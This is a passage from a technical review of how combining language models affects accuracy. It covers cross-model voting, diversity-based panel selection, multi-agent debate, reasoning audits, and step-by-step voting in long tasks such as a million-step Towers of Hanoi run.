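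The ordinary correlation between two models' errors barely predicted whether a pair would gain, because a low correlation can simply mean that one model is much worse than the other. Ali's rule works better because it includes the accuracy gap, but it is more reliable for ranking pairs than for predicting how much they gain. When Ali used the SuperGPQA figures to predict the size of the gain on GPQA Diamond, the predictions were slightly worse than assuming no gain.

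Chen tested mixing with the accuracy gap between models mostly removed, using six models that scored between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro. The test compared three votes from different models with three samples from the best one, so both sides used the same number of calls. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between models and 0.80 between samples of the best model. Over 60 random divisions of the samples, the mixed trio was more accurate by an average of 2.7 points, ranging from 1.0 to 5.0. This is the clearest evidence for mixing in Chen's study, but the test had at most 200 questions, so 2.7 points is about five questions. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and could be due to chance.

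Results are similar for questions about images. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared votes among 17 models that answer such questions. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, the plain vote scored 85.7% and the best model 82.9%. On two other tests, VQAv2 and GQA, the vote matched the best model or fell half a point short. Errors by models from different families were least correlated on TextVQA, at 0.46 compared with 0.53 and 0.58 on the other two tests. The top five models on TextVQA were also within about three points of each other, while on GQA the best model led the next by three points.

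### Choosing and weighting members for diversity

The developer's name was a poor guide for choosing models that make different errors, as in the surveys of shared errors. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different developers, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven developers gave an effective number of 1.93, lower than the average of 2.09 for panels of seven.

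Removing one redundant judge looked more useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was about average, but its errors closely matched Claude's and GPT-4o's, and removing it raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 73.3%. However, Kohli tried removing each of the nine judges in turn, and this was the largest change, so the gain is likely to be partly luck.

Measuring overlap directly normally takes questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a measure that needs only ordinary text. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and used a compression program to compare the responses. If C(x) is the compressed size of response x, and C(xy) is the compressed size of x and y joined together, the distance between them is

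(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Suppose two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they compress to 800 bytes together, the distance is 0.8. If they share more patterns and compress to only 700, it is 0.6. Length and choice of characters also affect this number, so Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each response, measured the distances again and removed the part that was predictable from the shuffled distances. The remainder depends on how the models order and structure their text.

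Pairs with a larger adjusted distance shared slightly fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The correlation averaged −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and for how similar the responses were in meaning.

They then scored all 501,942 possible panels of five for diversity, selected the top 200 and compared them with random panels of similar accuracy. A panel gave an answer only when at least three members agreed on it.

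| Per 100 questions | Diverse panels | Comparable random panels |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No answer | 16.2 | 15.7 |

Selecting for diversity removed about a tenth of the wrong answers, more than chance would explain. When four members had to agree, the diverse panels answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered. The experiment helps with choosing a better panel, but Tieman and Markou didn't compare the panels with their best members, so it doesn't show whether to use a panel at all.

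If the panel is already chosen, the alternative is to give near-duplicate models less weight. Five of Bugaud's 17 models belonged to one family, Qwen2.5-VL. On 2.5% of the VQAv2 questions, the best model was right and the majority was wrong. Giving each family one vote recovered about a third of the lost accuracy on these questions. But it also gave weak families more influence on easy questions, and overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 86.57% compared with 86.70% for a vote weighted by accuracy.

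A gentler rule worked better. It gives a model with accuracy p, in a family of n models whose best member has accuracy q, the weight

ln(p/(1 − p)) × q / n^0.4.

For a family of five, n^0.4 is about 1.9, so its members together count for about as much as 2.6 separate models. This vote scored higher than the accuracy-weighted vote by 0.17 points on VQAv2, 0.21 on TextVQA and 0.31 on GQA, where it matched the best single model. Bugaud calculated the accuracies from the test questions themselves, so the weights were based partly on the correct answers to those questions.

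A trained classifier did better still. It scored each candidate answer by how many models and model families supported it and how accurate those models usually were. On questions not used for training, it beat the best single model on all three tests, by 1.1, 3.6 and 2.2 points. These are the strongest mixed-panel results here, but they required thousands of questions with known answers.

Much of a large panel can be redundant. When votes were weighted by accuracy, a panel of one model from each of the eight families scored the same as all 17 models on GQA and 0.07 points lower on VQAv2. The smaller panel scored 0.7 points lower on TextVQA because the extra models from the strongest family helped there.

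### When the best member is unknown

All these comparisons identify the best member by looking at the answers, often on the same questions used to score the vote. A user who doesn't know which model is best can't select it, so the table compares plain votes with the average member, which is what picking a model at random would give on average.

| Panel and test | Average member | Vote | Best member |
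|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges, MNLI | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| 15 models, Colombian law | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| 17 models, VQAv2 | 78.7% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| 17 models, TextVQA | 72.5% | 85.7% | 82.9% |
| 17 models, GQA | 57.6% | 63.7% | 64.3% |

The vote beat the average member by 4.5 to 13 points. Voting protects a user from picking a bad model, which is useful when the members differ widely and the user knows nothing about them.

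However, most users know something about the models. In the Colombian test, a user could have picked the strongest listed model from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI by reputation, and any of the three would have beaten the vote.

Reputation is less reliable when the leading models perform similarly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of Kohli's judges on SNLI, 6.5 points ahead of the vote. On MNLI, which is the same task with different sentences, it scored 68.3%, 3.7 points behind the vote, so a user who had chosen Claude for its SNLI score would have done better there with the panel.

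Testing the models on even a small set of the user's own questions reduces this risk. With 100 labelled questions, the accuracy estimate for a model that is right 70% of the time has a margin of error of about nine points. That is precise enough to rule out the weakest members of a panel like the Colombian one, but not to rank models a few points apart. When models are that close, picking the wrong one lowers accuracy by only those few points, and a vote among them is also most likely to help.

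## Agents that read each other's answers before voting

Researchers call it debate when agents, often copies of one model, read each other's answers and may revise their own before the vote. In the mixed panels, no model saw another's answer before the vote.

First answers from one model are independent on any given question, but revised answers are not, because one agent's mistake is now in the other agents' prompts. This makes voting less useful. If five agents are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote on their independent answers is right 68% of the time. If they talk until they all agree, and each is still right 60% of the time, the vote is also right only 60% of the time. In this example, a debate that ends in full agreement has to raise each agent's accuracy by eight points to match a vote on the first answers.

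Reading each other's answers before voting might make the vote more accurate because agents can check each other's reasons. An agent that made an arithmetic slip may recognise the correct calculation when it reads one, even if only one other agent wrote it. But an agent may also give up a right answer because most of the others disagree.

### Teams of up to 30 agents

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested debate on each of their 13 open-weight models (3 to 20 billion parameters), using teams of up to 30 copies of the same model. Each debate had three rounds. In the second and third, each agent saw the first 120 tokens of every agent's previous response, including its own.

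Before any revision, larger teams were more likely to include an agent with the right answer, but their votes were barely more accurate. On GSM8K, a single agent was right on 34.3% of questions, and at least one of 30 agents was right on 54.4%. Increasing the team from two agents to 30 raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 points.

Revision helped far more. By the third round, teams of two had gained 26.5 points on GSM8K and teams of 30 had gained 26.6, although the larger teams made 90 calls per question instead of six. When teams grew from five agents to 30, third-round accuracy averaged over five tests fell for six models, rose for three and showed no clear change for the other four. Fortuna and Bertalanič suggest that a wrong intermediate result shared by several peers can sway the rest of the team.

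The table gives the results for teams of five. GSM-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers, and MMLU-Hard is a difficult part of MMLU.

| Test | Vote, first round | At least one agent right, first round | Vote, third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.1% | 43.3% | 61.9% |
| GSM-Hard | 18.7% | 23.2% | 32.9% |
| MATH-500 | 31.3% | 38.0% | 39.7% |
| MMLU-Hard | 52.9% | 61.5% | 55.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.5% | 86.6% | 84.4% |

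On the three mathematics tests, the final vote got more questions right than the agents had in the first round, even counting every question that at least one agent got right. On GSM8K, the team ended with the right answer on at least 19 of every 100 questions that all five agents had first answered wrong. Right answers spreading from one agent to another can't explain this, because no agent started with one.

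### Learning from peers or reasoning late

A more likely explanation is that the first-round prompt asked for the final answer before a brief rationale. The agents had to answer before working through the problem, so the second round was their first chance to use their own reasoning.

Fortuna and Bertalanič give an example they picked at random from the questions that two Llama 3.1-8B agents first got wrong and later got right. A house will be at 12 degrees at night, its pipes freeze below 32, and each log heats it by 5 degrees. Both agents answered that the owner needs six logs. The first then calculated in its rationale that 20 degrees of heating takes four logs, while the second divided 12 by 5. In the next round, both answered four and used the first agent's reasoning. The first agent could have corrected itself without a peer, but the second seems to have learned from the first.

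In a control test, giving a single agent five times as many tokens raised its GSM8K score by 12.4 points, nearly half the gain from revision. No agent in the experiment revised its answer without seeing other agents' work, so the results can't show how much of the rest of the gain came from reading that work.

Two of the 13 models, gpt-oss-20b and a version of DeepSeek-R1, reason before answering regardless of the prompt. For these two, a vote among 30 agents without discussion raised accuracy by an average of 5.0 points over a single agent, and two rounds of revision brought the total gain to only 6.0 points. Revision seems to add little when agents have already reasoned.

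Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, tested more directly whether the content of the messages matters. Five copies of Llama 3.1-8B debated 250 MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds and scored 56.7%. When the peer messages came from unrelated questions, the agents still scored 55.0%.

### Why debate can leave accuracy unchanged

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect little benefit from debate. In their model, an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random. For every answer it reads, it adds a ball of that answer's colour.

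Suppose the urn holds S balls, a share p of them in the colour of the right answer, and the agent reads n answers that are each right with probability p. The expected share after the update is

(pS + pn) / (S + n) = p.

An agent with ten balls, six of them right, can expect three of the five answers it reads to be right, which brings it to 9 out of 15, still 60%. In a particular debate it might read five right answers and move to 73%, or five wrong ones and move to 40%. These changes cancel out on average, however many rounds there are, which makes the process a martingale. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round.

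However, the agents in this model count answers and ignore the reasons for them. The theorem therefore leaves out the main way debate could help, so it can't show that debate never does. The flat accuracy is the stronger evidence, because the real agents could respond to good arguments.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) changes the model so that agents give more weight to confident answers. If agents tend to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, expected accuracy rises from round to round. That condition may be hard to meet. In Bahuguna's measurements, a small Qwen model was no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones on the same question.

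A simpler description uses two rates, the probability a that a wrong agent becomes right in a round and the probability b that a right agent becomes wrong. If a share p of agents is right, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the expected change in one round as

(1 − p)a − pb.

A round of debate raises accuracy only when the agents' starting accuracy is below a/(a + b), where a is the share of wrong answers that agents correct and b is the share of right answers that they change to wrong ones. If a is 20% and b is 10%, the boundary is 67%. Agents that start at 60% accuracy then rise to 62% after one round, and agents that start at 80% fall to 76%. Debate can therefore lower a strong model's accuracy even if agents correct errors at twice the rate they adopt them, because the model has more right answers to lose. The formula assumes that both rates stay the same however many peers are right.

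### How much of the gain comes from the vote

A debate among five agents includes a vote of five, so some of its advantage over a single agent comes from the vote rather than the discussion. Choi and colleagues separated the two effects by also taking a vote before the debate began. The table gives average accuracy over seven tests for debates in which every agent saw all the others' answers.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
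|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Averaged over both models, the plain vote scored 7.6 points higher than one agent, and two rounds of debate then lowered the score by 3.1 points. Voting therefore accounts for all of the 4.5-point gain that remained after debate. But two thirds of the loss came from one test, simple arithmetic, where Qwen scored 99% with a plain vote and 76% after debate. On the other six tests, the plain vote beat debate by an average of only 1.2 points.

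Debate did better in some settings. When the Qwen agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, two rounds of debate scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for the plain vote. Choi and colleagues also had agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised Qwen's average after two rounds from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote. When agents instead kept every right answer they had given, a rule that needs the answer key, the average reached 82.9% after five rounds. The agents gave enough right answers during the debates to beat the vote, but without this rule they changed too many of them to wrong ones.

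Many claims that debate helps are based on a comparison with one greedy answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results from nine studies of multi-agent systems, including debates. The systems beat a single greedy answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat a baseline that used several samples from one model. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures don't describe the literature as a whole.

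The number of calls also understates how much computation debate uses, because agents read each other's answers. The five agents in the MMLU-Pro experiment made 15 calls per question but used as many tokens as 22 ordinary samples. A vote among 16 samples used fewer tokens and scored 58.1%, compared with 56.7% for the debate. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the experiment rules out a large advantage for debate but not a small one.

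The debating agents also ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples, a difference that average accuracy doesn't show. Unanimity is therefore a weaker sign of reliability after a debate than among independent samples.

Debate should help most when each agent knows something the others don't, because voting alone doesn't let agents combine what they know. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a choice among four candidates. All five agents saw evidence favouring a wrong candidate, and each also saw a different part of the evidence for the right one. Debate scored 18.2% and a vote of five scored 7.7%, both below the 25% expected from random guessing. One agent with all the evidence scored 92.5%. All five agents mentioned all their private evidence in only 6% of cases. Larger models may share what they know more reliably than the one tested.

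### One agent with the whole budget

The tokens a debate would use can also go toward longer reasoning by a single agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested this on questions that require combining several facts. They gave one agent the same total number of reasoning tokens as each of five multi-agent designs, including a debate between two agents. They report that the single agent was best, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

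Their explanation is that agents write their messages from the context they have, so a message can't contain more information about the answer than the context does, and it may leave some out. This explanation holds only if a model makes good use of everything in its context. With long or noisy material, several agents that each filter part of it could do better. The budgets were harder to enforce on Google's Gemini models, where a single agent's visible reasoning often stopped well short of the limit. With a budget of 500 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% with debate on one of the two tests.

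In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on tasks where agents use tools over many steps, such as searching the web or repairing software. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, and gave teams and single agents the same total number of steps. Agents working in parallel without communicating succeeded on 37.0% of tasks on average, compared with 46.6% for one agent. The system joined the parallel agents' outputs without comparing them, so this result doesn't measure voting. It does show that success rates can fall when a fixed number of steps is divided among agents that repeat each other's work.

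The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time and a single agent 34.9%, since separate agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, agents that exchanged answers in rounds 33.2%, and parallel agents 17.0%. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a task. This threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical model they derived it from explained only 37% of the variation in new cases.

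### Averaging numerical estimates

Some questions ask for a rough quantity, such as how far all the people in Australia would reach if they joined hands in a line. Estimates rarely match exactly, so a program averages them instead of counting votes. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested ten of their models on 529 such questions. They measured each error as log₁₀(estimate/true value), so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1 and one ten times too low has an error of −1. They combined the estimates by averaging these logarithms, which is equivalent to using the geometric mean of the estimates.

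If a model's errors on a question have mean b and variance σ², the expected squared error of an average of N estimates is

b² + σ²/N.

Averaging reduces only the second term, because all of a model's samples share the first, which is the model's bias on that question. A model's estimates typically varied by a factor of about six around a centre that was wrong by a factor of about 100. Bias made up about 87% of the squared error, so even an unlimited number of samples could remove only the other 13%. With five agents, the average size of the error fell by about 6%.

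Letting the agents revise their estimates changed the share within a factor of ten of the true value by less than one percentage point. On the Australia question, the true value is about 46 million metres. Four of the five agents gave answers between 2.5 and 4 million, about a tenth of what their own calculations implied, and the fifth gave 25 million. After reading the others' answers, the fifth agent divided its result by ten to match them, although the prompt stated that consensus was not the goal.

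Mixing models worked much better. When five models from different developers each gave one estimate, the average of their estimates had 26% less error than a typical member's estimate, and less error than the best member's. On questions with exact answers, a majority vote among the same five models scored 2.5 points below the best member. The results differ because an average can be close to the truth even when every estimate is wrong, if some are too high and others too low.

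### Checking reasons instead of counting votes

A majority vote discards the agents' reasoning, and debate exposes every agent to the majority's opinion. Yang and colleagues developed an alternative, AgentAuditor, in which a separate model examines the points where the agents' reasoning diverges.

1. A program splits each agent's reasoning into short steps and merges similar steps, so that the solutions form a tree with a branch wherever they differ.
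2. At each branching point, the auditing model sees the steps that the solutions share and the next few steps of each branch.
3. It chooses the branch with the sounder reasoning and moves on to the next branching point, until one answer remains.

In one example about ordering pizza, most agents agreed on a wrong number. The auditor rejected one branch for mixing up quantities for pizzas of different sizes and another for counting a guest the question never mentioned. Both mistakes are easier to see in a single step than in a complete solution.

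Yang and colleagues tested the auditor on the output of four multi-agent systems, using small Llama and Qwen models. On four tests with Llama 3.1-8B, it scored 3.2 points higher on average than a majority vote over the same answers. The next table separates the questions where the majority was right from those where a minority was right but lost the vote.

| Share of questions answered correctly | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
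|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Model that judges complete solutions | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

AMC is a set of competition mathematics problems. The auditor read only the steps around each disagreement, so it used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the model that judged complete solutions.

Whether auditing helps depends on how often the minority is right. Suppose the majority is right on 84% of questions and a minority on another 10%. At the GSM8K rates, the auditor would correct 6.5 wrong answers per 100 questions and spoil 2.3 right ones. If the majority were right on 95% and a minority on 2%, it would correct 1.3 and spoil 2.6. The measured gains were smaller for better models but stayed positive. On GSM8K they were 3.3 to 4.1 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama and 0.4 to 0.7 points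 for Qwen2.5-7B, whose votes were already right more than 92% of the time.

The comparison with voting is not entirely fair, because Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on questions with known answers from the same sources as the tests. They included training cases where the popular branch was wrong so that the auditor would learn not to follow the majority.

In a related system, *MAESTRO* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a central agent chooses one answer from all the candidates in each round of discussion and sends it to the other agents, which then generate new answers. With Llama 8B on GSM8K, self-consistency scored 80.8%, ordinary debate 83.5% and the central-agent system 87.0%, or 89.3% after training for the task. Debate beat self-consistency here, but three agents debating for three rounds make nine model calls, so a fair comparison needs at least nine self-consistency samples.

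Coverage still limits both systems, and auditing also works only when the agents' reasoning visibly differs. If all the agents make the same mistake at the same step, the tree has no branch there and the auditor has nothing to compare.

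## Systems that vote at every step of a long task

The experiments described so far used a vote to choose the final answer to a question. A system can also vote after each step of a long task and pass only the winning result to the next step, which can remove an error before later steps build on it. This is the closest language models have come to von Neumann's design, in which majority gates restore a signal while the machine runs.

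### Why a small error rate ruins a long task

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes s steps with probability p^s. With a 1% error rate per step, its chance of success is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. For a million steps, its chance is only 37% even with an error rate of one in a million.

A common test is Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models that write out the whole solution in one answer usually succeed with up to five or six disks and almost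 always fail with more. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit algorithm for a version of the puzzle and found that accuracy fell with the number of moves, as would be expected if small random errors accumulated.

Other long outputs can have fewer points where an error is likely. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that errors in text concentrate at a few key tokens. If an answer of 1,000 tokens has 50 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the rest are almost never wrong, the whole answer is right 61% of the time. The argument combines findings from other studies, and nobody has yet measured the error rates of key tokens and other tokens on the same test.

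A longer task can also raise the error rate per step. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) compared how well a model did the first 24 steps of a calculation when the task ended there and when it continued to step 48. The model did worse on those 24 steps in the longer task for 65 of 100 calculations, and better for 17. An error rate measured on short tasks can therefore underestimate the rate on long ones, unless each step runs separately.

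### One step per call

MAKER, which Meyerson and colleagues built at Cognizant, runs each step separately. Every call to the model contains the puzzle's rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns one move and the resulting position, and the next call starts from there without any of the earlier reasoning.

The strategy makes each step simple. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

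For each step, MAKER draws samples until one answer has k more votes than any other, a rule called first-to-ahead-by-k voting. Two samples count as the same answer only if both the move and the new position match exactly.

MAKER also discards some samples before counting votes, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. In the main run, it rejected answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. An overlong answer is often a sign of confusion. In one sample, the model misread which disks it could move and found three legal moves when, according to the instructions, there should have been only one. It went over the same moves repeatedly until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. Each discarded sample has to be replaced with another call, so if a share v of samples passes the filter, the number of calls rises by a factor of 1/v.

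### The chance of a clean run

Suppose that a sample is right with probability p, and that all wrong samples give the same answer, which is the worst case for the vote. Let q = 1 − p. Every sequence of votes that ends in a right decision has a mirror image, with the right and wrong votes swapped, that ends in a wrong one. The winner leads by k votes in both, so the first sequence is (p/q)^k times as likely as the second. The odds of a right decision are therefore (p/q)^k to one, as for any lead of k votes, and its probability is

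1 / (1 + (q/p)^k).

If p is the same at every step, the chance of completing s steps without a wrong decision is

(1 + (q/p)^k)^(−s).

With p = 0.99, q/p is 1/99. Over 1,048,575 steps, a required lead of two votes would produce about 107 wrong decisions on average. A lead of three would produce about one, with a 34% chance of none in the whole run. A lead of four would produce about 0.01, with a 99% chance of none.

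To succeed with probability t, the system needs a lead of about

k ≈ (ln s − ln(−ln t)) / ln(p/q),

rounded up. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At p = 0.99, each additional vote in the lead lets the system handle about 99 times as many steps with the same reliability. In the legend behind the puzzle, monks are moving 64 disks, which takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves. In theory, a lead of 11 votes would be enough for a 95% chance of a clean run.

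Each vote increases the right answer's lead by p − q = 2p − 1 on average, so a step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes when wrong decisions are rare. The next table gives the lead and the average number of votes needed for a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle.

| Chance that a sample is right | Lead needed | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 |
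| 0.6 | 42 | 210 |
| 0.51 | 421 | about 21,000 |

The rule is efficient because it draws extra samples only where the first ones disagree. At p = 0.99, reaching a lead of three takes 3.06 votes on average, and the decision is wrong about once in 970,000 steps. A majority vote over five samples is wrong about once in 100,000 steps, so a fixed vote would need seven samples at every step to be more accurate than the lead-of-three rule.

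### Why longer blocks cost more

MAKER could save calls by having the model do several steps at a time and voting on the whole block, but two samples would then agree only if they matched on every step. If the model gets each step right with probability p, a sample gets all m steps in a block right with probability p^m. As m grows, most samples contain at least one mistake, and few of those samples match.

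Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the total cost grows exponentially with the number of steps in a block. If a step costs the same inside a block as on its own, the total is proportional to 1/p^(m−1), where p is the probability that the model gets a step right and m is the number of steps per block. At p = 0.99, using blocks of ten steps instead of single steps raises the total cost by only 9%, but blocks of 100 steps multiply it by 2.7 and blocks of 1,000 by about 23,000.

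At the extreme, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* voted only once, over complete runs. This gained little because the vote couldn't repair early mistakes.

### The million-step run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on 10,000 randomly chosen steps of the 20-disk puzzle. Small models without long reasoning made about as few errors as reasoning models, and the error rate barely changed as the number of disks increased. They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini because it had the lowest expected cost of the proprietary models.

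They required a lead of three votes. According to the formula, that lead gives a 95% chance of a clean run only if the model errs on fewer than about 0.36% of steps. For answers of ordinary length, gpt-4.1-mini's error rate was about 0.1%.

The system completed all 1,048,575 steps without an error, using at least 3.1 million model calls. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially from round to round, as the theory predicts. The run would also have succeeded with a simpler rule, where the first answer to reach three votes wins.

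### Steps that go wrong repeatedly

The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate. Meyerson and colleagues first checked for shared errors by running the 10,000 test steps twice with gpt-4.1-mini, and no step went wrong in both runs. This result doesn't rule out hundreds of shared errors in the full puzzle. If 0.03% of the puzzle's steps, or more than 300, went wrong in both runs, a sample of 10,000 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none of them.

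The full run did contain such steps. If every step had the same error rate of one in a thousand, we would expect the first two votes to both be wrong on about one step in the whole puzzle. Before filtering, this happened on many more steps, especially when a program tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of rejecting them.

Filtering out long and misformatted answers led to fewer of these double errors. It barely changed the average error rate because long answers were rare, although about 10% of those over 700 tokens were wrong. The filter also rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, which is a rule of the puzzle, so part of the benefit came from a simple test of correctness rather than of format. Another task would need its own version of that test.

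Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The third peg held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 at the top, and the prompt listed the disks from bottom to top. The right move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. Some samples read the list backwards, took disk 14 for the top of the stack and moved disk 13 onto it. These samples did not all give the same resulting position, so MAKER counted them as two different answers, which made it easier for the right one to win. Further samples after the decision confirmed that the right answer was the most common. Meyerson and colleagues found no obvious reason why a few steps were so much harder than the rest.

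The paper suggests rewording the prompt between samples, so that a misreading caused by one wording is less likely to recur. The run, however, used nearly identical conditions for every vote, with the first sample at temperature 0 and the others at 0.1.

### A shorter puzzle on which voting fails

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same voting rule on Checkers Jumping. The board is a row of 2n + 1 cells, with n red checkers at one end, n blue ones at the other and one empty cell between them. The two colours must swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt contained a strategy and each call did one step. The table gives the share of complete solutions without an error, including results for LEAD, the paper's own method.

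| Model | Checkers per colour | Moves | No vote | Lead of three votes | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

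Voting was very effective on some boards, raising GPT-5.2's success rate from 4% to 96% with 16 checkers per colour. It failed completely on others, even though these tasks had only a few hundred steps. The number of steps can't explain the failures, because GPT-5.2 did better with 14 and 16 checkers than with 13.

The cause was a few hard steps. Most steps had almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way. The wrong answer is then more likely than the right one to gain a three-vote lead. If each sample had a 47% chance of being right on two steps, those steps alone would lower the success rate of a whole run to about 17%, close to o4-mini's result with 12 checkers. On Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step.

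On the hardest steps, the models had trouble copying a long row of identical checkers. They typically left one out or added one, which made the new board the wrong length. This mistake is less likely in Towers of Hanoi because the disks have different numbers. Pushkin and Abbé suggested numbering the checkers too but did not test it.

They present the result as a possible limit of MAKER and doubt that red-flagging would catch errors the model makes confidently. However, their test did not include red-flagging. A filter like MAKER's would probably have caught many of these errors, since it only needs to count the cells on the board. The experiment is strong evidence against voting alone, but weaker evidence against MAKER as a whole.

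LEAD lets the model look ahead when the votes disagree. It works as follows:

1. The system takes n samples of the next step and accepts the answer if they are unanimous.
2. If they are not, the model writes out eight steps at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. The system discards any continuation that contradicts the moves already made.
3. Each continuation counts as one vote on the current step, and voting ends when an answer leads by three.

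This helps because a model that usually gets a step wrong when it starts at that step can get it right when it starts from an earlier position. Without votes from the earlier position, o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers fell from 76% to zero.

With o4-mini and 13 checkers, the method used 4.7 times as many tokens as ordinary voting at each step. It also depends on disagreement among samples to find the hard steps. For GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers, all 17 samples agreed on a wrong answer so often that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of samples to 70, drawn from a stored pool. The method then used 21 times as many tokens as ordinary voting.

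The hard steps were largely different for each model. A vote among several models might therefore get past them, but that remains untested.

### Tasks without a known plan

Both puzzles come with a complete strategy, a known division into steps and a way to check every move. Meyerson and colleagues chose this setting to separate carrying out a plan from finding one. A short program could solve either puzzle, so the experiments matter only as tests of reliability. In most other tasks, the model also has to decide what the steps are.

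Meyerson and colleagues made a small start on having agents divide a task into steps themselves, using multiplication. One group of agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, a second group voted on the proposals, and the process repeated up to a fixed depth. Agents then voted on the answers and on how to combine them. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini correctly multiplied every test pair of five-digit numbers and about 95% of the six-digit pairs. However, multiplication still has one right answer at every stage.

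*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) notes that open-ended writing, and planning without intermediate checks, may not divide into steps that are clearly right or wrong. Without such steps, p is undefined and the formula for a clean run can't be used.

A web agent that books a trip or edits a page has to choose an action at every step, such as clicking a button or typing a search, and several actions may be equally good. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b propose up to 20 actions at each step and carried out the most common one.

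The two main tests were WebArena-Lite and Online-Mind2Web. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks of about 8 to 12 steps, and a program checks the results. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on real websites, averaging 17 steps, and another model judges the results.

| Candidates per step | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens per task (WebArena-Lite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% | 96,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% | 460,000 |
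| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% | 920,000 |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% | 1,800,000 |

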